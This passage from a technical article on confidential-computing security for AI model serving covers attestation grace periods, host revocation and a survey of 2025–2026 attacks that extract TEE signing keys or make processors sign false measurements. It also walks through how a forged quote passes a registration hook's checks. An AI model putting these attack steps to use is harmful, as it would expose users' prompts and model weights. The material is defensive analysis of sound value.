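A verifier that requests Intel's data without the setting "early" can therefore report UpToDate for a host that lacks the fixes from February 2026. Intel's service applies new levels immediately, so an operator who uses it and keeps a local verifier as a backup could have two policies without knowing it.

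*Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a post by Scott_R_Intel on Intel's forum, explains that a verifier can request the data for a particular recovery by number. An operator can therefore enforce recovery 20 while the fleet installs the fixes for 21. Fortanix, a security company, recommends that verifiers also check that the number in the data is recent enough.

The length of the grace period should depend on the repair. For recovery 21, a server needs a new TDX module, which some hypervisors can install without a restart. For recovery 20, owners of TDX servers had to get new main firmware from the manufacturer, which can take much longer. A grace period doesn't help once Intel stops servicing a processor, because Intel gives that processor no positive result from the next recovery onwards, and the operator has to replace it.

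Flashbots' *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) reports that the company fixed the flaws in all affected systems before the disclosure. Flashbots didn't count its BuilderNet service as affected, because it has no untrusted privileged users, the likely attackers. It planned to patch those hosts shortly after the disclosure. The post gives the new TDX module version as 1.5.25, but Intel's advisory lists versions up to 1.5.28 as affected on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons. Flashbots doesn't mention that advisory and may use other processors. Still, a hook should check the version in the quote instead of relying on an owner's statement that a host is patched.

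Chip makers also make mistakes. From mid-May to August 2025, Intel's "early" data for recovery 19 required a main firmware update for some SGX servers that needed only a simpler microcode update, according to Scott_R_Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*. A strict hook could have refused properly patched hosts for almost three months. Intel's verification library also left some TDX module advisories out of its results until a release in late 2025. A hook that rejected hosts with particular advisories could have missed those, although the TCB status and date were correct.

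### Revoked keys

An attacker who has a host's attestation key can forge the answer to every recheck, so a grace period only gives the attacker more time. The hook should search its stored evidence for all hosts that used the key and remove them. It also needs its own block list, because cached revocation data can be weeks old.

Getting the machine back into service may be difficult. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a post on Intel's forum, Elod asked what an owner should do after someone extracts a server's PCK and how long recovery takes. Nobody had answered by November 2025. Until Intel documents a procedure, an operator should expect to replace the processor.

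### When the verifier is unavailable

If hosts must pass rechecks to stay registered, an outage can remove the whole fleet instead of only delaying new registrations. For example, if certificates last 30 minutes and the hook can't renew them, every host drops out within half an hour. Intel recommends retrying, but that helps only with short interruptions.

A cache reduces the risk but can fail too. Microsoft recommends Azure's cache of Intel's data partly because it reduces dependence on outside services. *Azure THIM has expired* (Curtis, May 2025) reported that the cache was serving data from 2023 and that the expired certificates kept the company's services from starting.

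During an outage, the hook can still send a nonce, verify the signatures with its stored root certificates and compare the measurements with those from the host's last successful check. If nothing has changed on the host, the main remaining risk is that a chip maker has published a new flaw or revoked a key since that check. That justifies extending the certificates of existing hosts for a few hours, with a firm limit because an attacker may have caused the outage. The hook shouldn't admit new hosts or release keys until full verification works again.

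### Taking a host out of service

Removing a host takes several steps, and the reason for the removal affects some of them:

1. **Stop new requests.** The registry marks the host as unavailable and tells every gateway immediately.
2. **Drain or disconnect.** Before a planned update, the gateway lets current requests finish, up to a time limit. After a suspicious failure, it closes the connections and sends the requests to another host. The failed host has already seen those prompts, but its replies no longer reach users.
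3. **Revoke the credential.** The hook revokes the certificate and blocks the server's hardware identity, so the owner can't register it again under another name. The key broker blocks it too.
4. **Preserve evidence.** The operator isolates the host from the network but leaves it running, because a restart erases the PCRs and anything held only in memory.
5. **List the affected requests.** The list starts at the last successful check, since the change could have happened at any time after it. An attack that new evidence can't reveal may have started earlier.
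6. **Rebuild.** Spina and colleagues recommend a complete redeployment instead of a repair. The new installation then registers from the beginning.

They also write that revoking keys makes a failed workload "effectively" inert, but a serving host usually has the decrypted weights in memory already.

Confidential VMs make step 4 harder because investigators who copy the memory from outside get only ciphertext. A program inside the VM could make a readable copy, but the attacker may control that program. The operator should therefore send logs to another machine while the host is still healthy. Any readable memory copy will contain users' prompts, so few people should have access to it.

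An operator can automate most of these steps but should limit how many hosts the system removes without human approval. If a hundred hosts fail within minutes of an update, the cause is more likely to be a missing reference value than separate break-ins on every host. The limit should cover only failures that match the update, such as an unlisted image with a valid signature from the operator's team. Otherwise, an attacker who tampered with enough hosts at once could use the limit to keep them in service.

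## When a compromised machine passes the check

The registration hook's ten checks depend on the processor keeping its signing key secret and measuring software accurately. Since September 2025, researchers have defeated one or the other of these protections on nearly every kind of server processor that offers confidential VMs. An owner who uses these attacks can read every prompt on a host and still submit evidence with valid signatures.

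### Devices on the memory bus

A confidential VM's data leaves the processor encrypted and travels to the memory modules over a set of wires called the memory bus. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot, where it can record or change the traffic. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that earlier research had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000. Three attacks in autumn 2025 needed equipment costing $1,000 or less.

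| Attack | Cost | Memory type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Stole an SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Read and changed SGX memory; broke SEV-SNP attestation |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Stole the key behind SGX and TDX quotes; stole keys from inside an SEV-SNP VM |

WireTap uses a passive eavesdropping device. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the researchers, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes. They used it to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that keeps its data in SGX, and received a secret that only attested machines should get.

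Researchers at KU Leuven and in Birmingham built the Battering RAM device, which changes memory traffic. KU Leuven describes it as a sequel to their 2024 attack BadRAM, which made two addresses lead to the same physical memory. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, and AMD's firmware now checks for such aliases at boot. The new device behaves normally during boot, then redirects addresses "with just a flip of a switch", as its makers told The Hacker News in 2025. An SEV-SNP report can therefore show that the alias check succeeded on a machine with the device installed.

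TEE.fail extended the bus attacks to DDR5, which current servers use. The attacker must also control the host's operating system, as a server's owner normally does. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes, while other accounts say about fifteen. Chuang and colleagues tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth Xeon generations and Xeon 6 as affected.

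The consequences differ between Intel and AMD. Intel's signing software keeps its keys in main memory, where an attacker on the memory bus can extract them. AMD's Secure Processor signs reports itself, and TEE.fail didn't extract its key. It did extract a signing key from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, running inside an SEV-SNP VM. AMD's ciphertext hiding didn't prevent this, because it hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor but not from someone on the bus. An attacker could steal the private key for an AMD host's certificate the same way and impersonate the host without forging any evidence.

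### How repeated ciphertext reveals a key

Intel's and AMD's server processors mix each memory address into the encryption, so the same data encrypts differently at different addresses. But the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes. If a program keeps writing "yes" or "no" to one address, an observer sees only two ciphertexts there. Once the observer knows which one means "yes", the encryption no longer hides the answers.

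A signing key can leak in the same way. To sign a quote, the program picks a secret number *k* and processes it a few bits at a time. Each group of bits selects an entry from a table in memory. An observer who has already recorded the ciphertext of every entry can recognise the selected ones and work out *k*. Leaving out the division remainders that real signatures use, the signature contains

*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k*

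where *h* is the hash of the message, *r* is a public part of the signature and *d* is the private key. Suppose *h* = 10, *r* = 3 and *s* = 10. Without *k*, many values of *d* would fit. If the observer knows that *k* = 7, then 10 × 7 = 10 + 3*d*, so *d* = 20. Chuang and colleagues needed to watch only one signing operation.

An update can't fix this, because Intel told the researchers that new microcode can't change the memory encryption engine. Intel's older SGX for desktop computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted these attacks, but Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. It also protected at most 512 megabytes of memory, while the server design can protect up to a terabyte. A server bought today will probably stay vulnerable to bus attacks for as long as it runs.

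### A forged quote against the ten checks

TEE.fail extracted the PCK, which certifies the key that signs quotes. With it, the researchers could certify their own signing key and put any measurements they liked in a quote. They took the PCK from a machine with the status UpToDate, so their forged quotes had that status too. One quote with nonsensical measurements passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

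Suppose a dishonest partner has stolen a PCK and runs the serving program in an ordinary VM, where the partner can read everything. The hook's checks would go like this:

| Checks | What the partner submits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3: nonce, signatures, report data | A new quote that covers the hook's own values | Pass |
| 4–6: debug mode, TCB, measurements | The approved values | Pass |
| 7: GPUs | Genuine reports from GPUs in another computer | Pass if the operator's record lists those GPUs |
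| 8: image and weights | The approved digests | Pass |
| 9: inventory | The identity of the processor with the stolen key | Pass only if that processor is in the record |

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the GPU part of the attack on dstack, the framework under Phala's and NEAR AI's systems. They presented a genuine NVIDIA-signed attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran a chat interface for a language model and a programming notebook without any TEE protection. Including a hash of the GPU reports in the CPU quote wouldn't have stopped them, because they could write the quote themselves.

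Intel's certificate ties a PCK to one platform, so checking that platform against the operator's inventory is the only reliable obstacle left. This check stops a stranger who has bought a second-hand server and stolen its key, but not a partner who steals the key of a server the operator has already listed.

### The root seed of AMD's Milan processors

An attacker doesn't always have to open the server. In May 2026, Shen and Qin published the first half of a software-only attack on Milan. In that half, MilanLaunchy, they ran their own code on the Secure Processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had listed in 2021 without technical details. In the second half, BadFuse, they extracted the root seed from which the chip derives all its signing keys. AMD had blocked reads of the fuses that store the seed but had not properly blocked writes to them.

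The attacker needs full control of the host and a way to replace the contents of its firmware chip, which an administrator can do remotely through the baseboard management controller. The researchers used an EPYC 7413 processor and no special equipment. One of their two methods is cheap but slow, because it takes a restart for each of the seed's 256 bits.

With the seed, an attacker can calculate the signing key for every firmware version, so AMD's separate keys no longer protect the newer versions. Updating the firmware doesn't fix this, because the chip's permanent boot code can't block old firmware. An owner can load a vulnerable version, extract the seed and reinstall the latest one. A validly signed report that lists a Milan chip and the newest firmware version may therefore come from the chip's Secure Processor or be forged by a script on another computer.

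AMD replied in April that BadFuse needed no action because it depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a vulnerability that was already public. That isn't a good answer, because the 2021 fix doesn't stop the old firmware from loading, so a verifier has no version number that it can safely require.

An attacker can use a stolen seed to forge reports for only one chip, so an inventory still keeps out strangers who have their own Milan chips. It doesn't protect against the operator of a listed Milan server, even though SEV-SNP exists to protect the VM from that operator. A fleet should therefore refuse Milan hosts that another company runs. The hook can recognise Milan chips from the processor family's intermediate certificate.

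### Genuine processors that sign false measurements

In another group of attacks, the signing key stays secret but the processor signs something untrue. An internal network called Infinity Fabric connects the smaller chips and other components that make up a modern AMD processor, and the host's software configures parts of this network. A team at ETH Zurich found that malicious settings can undermine the Secure Processor. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* describes this as a new class of vulnerability.

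*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack on SEV-SNP that uses altered main firmware. When the Secure Processor sets up SEV-SNP, it writes a table that records which VM owns each page of memory. The altered firmware changes the routing of the processor's internal network so that some of these writes never reach memory, and the table then doesn't block the hypervisor. This lets the hypervisor overwrite the page where the Secure Processor keeps a VM's launch measurement and debug setting.

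That page is encrypted, but an attacker can start the approved image, copy the ciphertext of its measurement, and paste it over the measurement of a malicious image. The Secure Processor then signs a report with the approved measurement. This worked every time. The attacker can also switch on debug mode by changing the encrypted setting until it happens to decrypt to "on". In 1,006 experiments, this took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds.

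Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, got similar results without modifying the firmware. They made the Secure Processor write to other on-chip components' control registers, which the hypervisor isn't allowed to change. This switched off the checks on devices' memory access, so an ordinary graphics card could write to protected memory. All 100,000 attempts to enable debug mode succeeded, each in at most 25 milliseconds.

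A third attack, Staleus, makes the Secure Processor use outdated data from main memory while the newer values are still in the main processor's caches. It also breaks the secrecy and integrity of SEV-SNP VMs.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse | Host and firmware chip | EPYC 7413 | Forged reports for any firmware version |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and main firmware | EPYC server with an ASRock board | False measurement, debug mode |
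| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | EPYC 9124 (Zen 4), EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | False measurement, debug mode |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | SEV-SNP | Access to the VM's memory |

The debug attacks are a particular problem for a registration hook, which requires debug mode to be off. The owner can register an honest VM, turn on debug mode a minute later, read the prompts and then restore the original setting. Every report from before and after the attack would correctly show that debug mode was off.

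A minimum firmware version helps here, unlike with Milan. Fabricked and BreakFAST change the measurement but not the signing key, so a host without the fix still reports its old version. But the fix takes time. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, and the public learned of it in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. During the embargo, AMD tells cloud companies before their customers so that the companies can install the patch, but Schlüter and colleagues point out that these companies may be the attackers.

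### Later attacks

More attacks followed in 2026. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues describe how host software can tamper with an SEV-SNP VM's stack pointer, which keeps track of a program's temporary data. AMD's fix raised the security version, so a verifier can require the fix.

Mior and Skyfall are two further attacks on AMD's EPYC processors. Both require control of the hypervisor, and Mior also requires control of the main firmware. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AMD listed fixes dated 12 August but planned to give server makers the complete firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. If an operator required the Mior fix in early December, many honest partners might not be able to install it yet. On 14 September the same outlet reported another attack, DDRop, which breaks both TDX and SEV-SNP.

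The Infinity Fabric attacks don't apply directly to Intel's processors, but that is weak evidence that Intel's design is sounder. Schlüter and colleagues chose AMD because it publishes documentation and some source code, and gave up on Intel because Intel's equivalent checks are undocumented.

On Intel, an attacker may also be able to read prompts without interfering with attestation. *OTRO* (2026) describes TDXRay, an attack from the host on an unmodified TDX VM. The tokeniser looks up each piece of the prompt in an encrypted table. The host can still observe which parts of the table the tokeniser reads, and can work out the words from them. The reconstructed prompts were over 90% similar to the originals across several families of models.

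The VM in that attack runs the approved software on a sound processor, so its attestation evidence is true. The remedy is a tokeniser whose memory accesses don't depend on the text, which *OTRO* tries to build. If such a tokeniser proves fast enough, an operator could put it in the approved image and use the existing measurement checks to enforce its use.

### Physical attacks and the vendors' scope

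Intel says TEE.fail doesn't change its earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigations. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, observes that the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks.

The exclusion makes sense for a bank that rents a VM from a large cloud company. The bank wants protection from the company's software and administrators, and relies on guards and locked doors to prevent physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues object that many services use TEEs because they don't want to trust the operator. On networks such as Chutes and Targon, the possible attacker owns the server and can open the case and attach a device whenever they like.

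Both sides are right about their own case, but a verifier can't tell from the processor's evidence which case applies. UpToDate status covers firmware, not the physical security of the building. An operator who accepts hosts from outside therefore needs separate evidence of who physically controls each processor.

### Who vouches for the processor

The simplest such evidence is the hook's inventory, if it lists only processors in buildings the operator trusts. It works even against forged quotes, because the chip maker has tied the stolen key to an identity that the forger can't change.

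An inventory is harder to maintain when another company houses the servers and replaces them without notice. Sakurai's TEE Anchor lets that company sign a certificate for each processor's identifier. The verifier checks the ordinary evidence first, then compares the identifier in it with the one in the certificate. The certificate covers the identifier instead of the attestation key because the key changes with every TCB update. In tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The company can also revoke a certificate as soon as it sells a server or suspects tampering, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

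Sakurai argues that the same certificate protects TLS connections against relay attacks, assuming that private keys leak only through physical attacks. Mior and the software flaws at NEAR AI make that assumption doubtful, so a hook should still tie the evidence to the connection.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) works much the same way. The owner signs a statement about the platform instance ID, a number in the certificate that accompanies each quote. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* said the tools weren't available yet, but Sakurai reports Intel now ships POE with its attestation software. POE covers only SGX and TDX.

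POE is useful for second-hand servers because a factory reset gives the platform a new ID, so endorsements of the old one no longer match. If someone stole the old key, the owner can reset the machine, have the new ID endorsed and tell verifiers to reject the old one. But any owner can sign an endorsement, so a stranger can truthfully state that they own a server in their garage. POE therefore helps only if the hook has a list of owners whose buildings are trusted.

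Proof of Cloud is for cases where the owner can't or won't sign. An alliance of several organisations keeps a registry of processors and their locations, and a majority must approve each addition. Members may visit a data centre to confirm that a particular processor is there. This avoids relying on one company's word, but it is slow, and a visit shows only where the processor was that day. When the *Physical integrity* post was written, human witnesses were the only method in use. The alliance also plans to use the host's TPM as evidence, which would add the TPM's own weaknesses and, by Sakurai's account, 300 to 550 milliseconds for each quote.

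Large cloud companies can vouch for their own machines. On Azure, Microsoft's certificate for the virtual TPM's key shows that the VM runs in Azure. On Amazon's cloud, a VLEK signature links an SEV-SNP report to Amazon. But AMD delivers the VLEK to a chip protected by that chip's own key, so on Milan processors it depends on the seed that Shen and Qin extracted. Amazon also offers Nitro Enclaves, isolated VMs whose evidence Amazon signs directly. They are the easiest to verify, but they lack the kind of memory encryption Intel and AMD offer and don't protect against an Amazon insider with physical access.

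Google had no such signature for its TDX and SEV-SNP machines when *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared. Its author could run Google's published firmware on a home server and produce evidence that looked just like Google's. Flashbots now looks up Google's processors in a public registry, which seems to close much of this gap for TDX.

Every remedy except excluding processors adds somebody to the list of parties that must be honest and careful.

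| Remedy | Processors | Whom the operator must trust besides the chip maker |
|---|---|---|
| Own inventory | Any with a readable identifier | Its own records and whoever houses the servers |
| TEE Anchor | Intel, AMD and, in emulation, Arm | The organisation that signs, including its building security |
| Intel POE | Intel | The owner that signs, including its building security |
| Proof of Cloud | Those in the registry | The witnesses and a majority of the alliance |
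| Azure's certificate | Azure's Intel and AMD machines | Microsoft, for both the building and the paravisor |
| Amazon's VLEK or Nitro signature | Amazon's machines | Amazon |
| Excluding processors | All that remain | Nobody new |

Excluding vulnerable processors doesn't require trusting anything new, though it works only for flaws that other processors don't have. Excluding Milan removes a serious software attack, but almost every processor an operator could buy is vulnerable to a bus attack.

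### How networks changed admission

The WireTap researchers recommended that networks stop letting arbitrary machines join as trusted nodes. According to the *Physical integrity* post, whose author works for a company that builds such a network, every network that published a response already had controls beyond attestation or added them, and none said it would stay open to anyone with a valid quote.

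Secret now accepts machines on Azure without manual approval, because Microsoft's signature shows where they are. Other machines must be on an allowlist or approved by a network vote. Secret, NEAR, Oasis and Nillion also announced a joint effort on Proof of Cloud. BuilderNet, which prepares blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, already restricted its operators and their IP addresses. Chuang and colleagues had shown on a test instance that a malicious operator could steal BuilderNet's configuration secrets and profit from seeing other people's transactions early.

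Automata runs a service that checks Intel quotes for many blockchain projects, and a forged quote passed its check. The code worked correctly, since the quote's signature was valid. A project was at risk if it based its admission decision on that result alone, and a model gateway would be too if it admitted any host with a valid token from a verification service.

### A hyperscale data centre and a stranger's server

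TEE.fail's equipment fits in a briefcase. To use it in one of Google's data centres, an attacker would have to get past armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control, attach the device to the right server among many thousands, and leave unnoticed. An insider could skip some of these steps, and SecurityWeek lists rogue employees, technicians and law enforcement among the people who might briefly get access. It also mentions tampering with memory modules during manufacture or shipping, which the data centre's guards would not detect. Even so, such an attack would be risky and would probably leave traces.

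A stranger with a server at home can spend a week attacking it, fail several times and buy another. The equipment for the attack costs little compared with a server with eight GPUs. The stranger also chooses which machine to register, and can attack it before the operator knows it exists.

Large cloud companies have a different weakness. A court or government agency can order them to hand over data, possibly in secret. The *Physical integrity* post notes that in 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and can forbid the recipient to tell anyone. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025, argues in a passage the post quotes that the technology's real use is to make forced disclosure too expensive. Spreading a fleet over several countries doesn't solve the problem if every host holds the same secrets.

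The risk of an attack also grows with the number of owners. Suppose a fleet has 100 hosts with 100 different owners, and each owner has a 1% chance of attacking their server in a given year. The chance of at least one attack that year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the model's weights are secret, a single attacker can leak them, because every host has a full copy. That attacker would see only about 1% of the prompts, as long as the gateway spreads them evenly. If all 100 hosts were in one well-guarded building, the operator would depend on a single company, but that company would have far more to lose from being caught.
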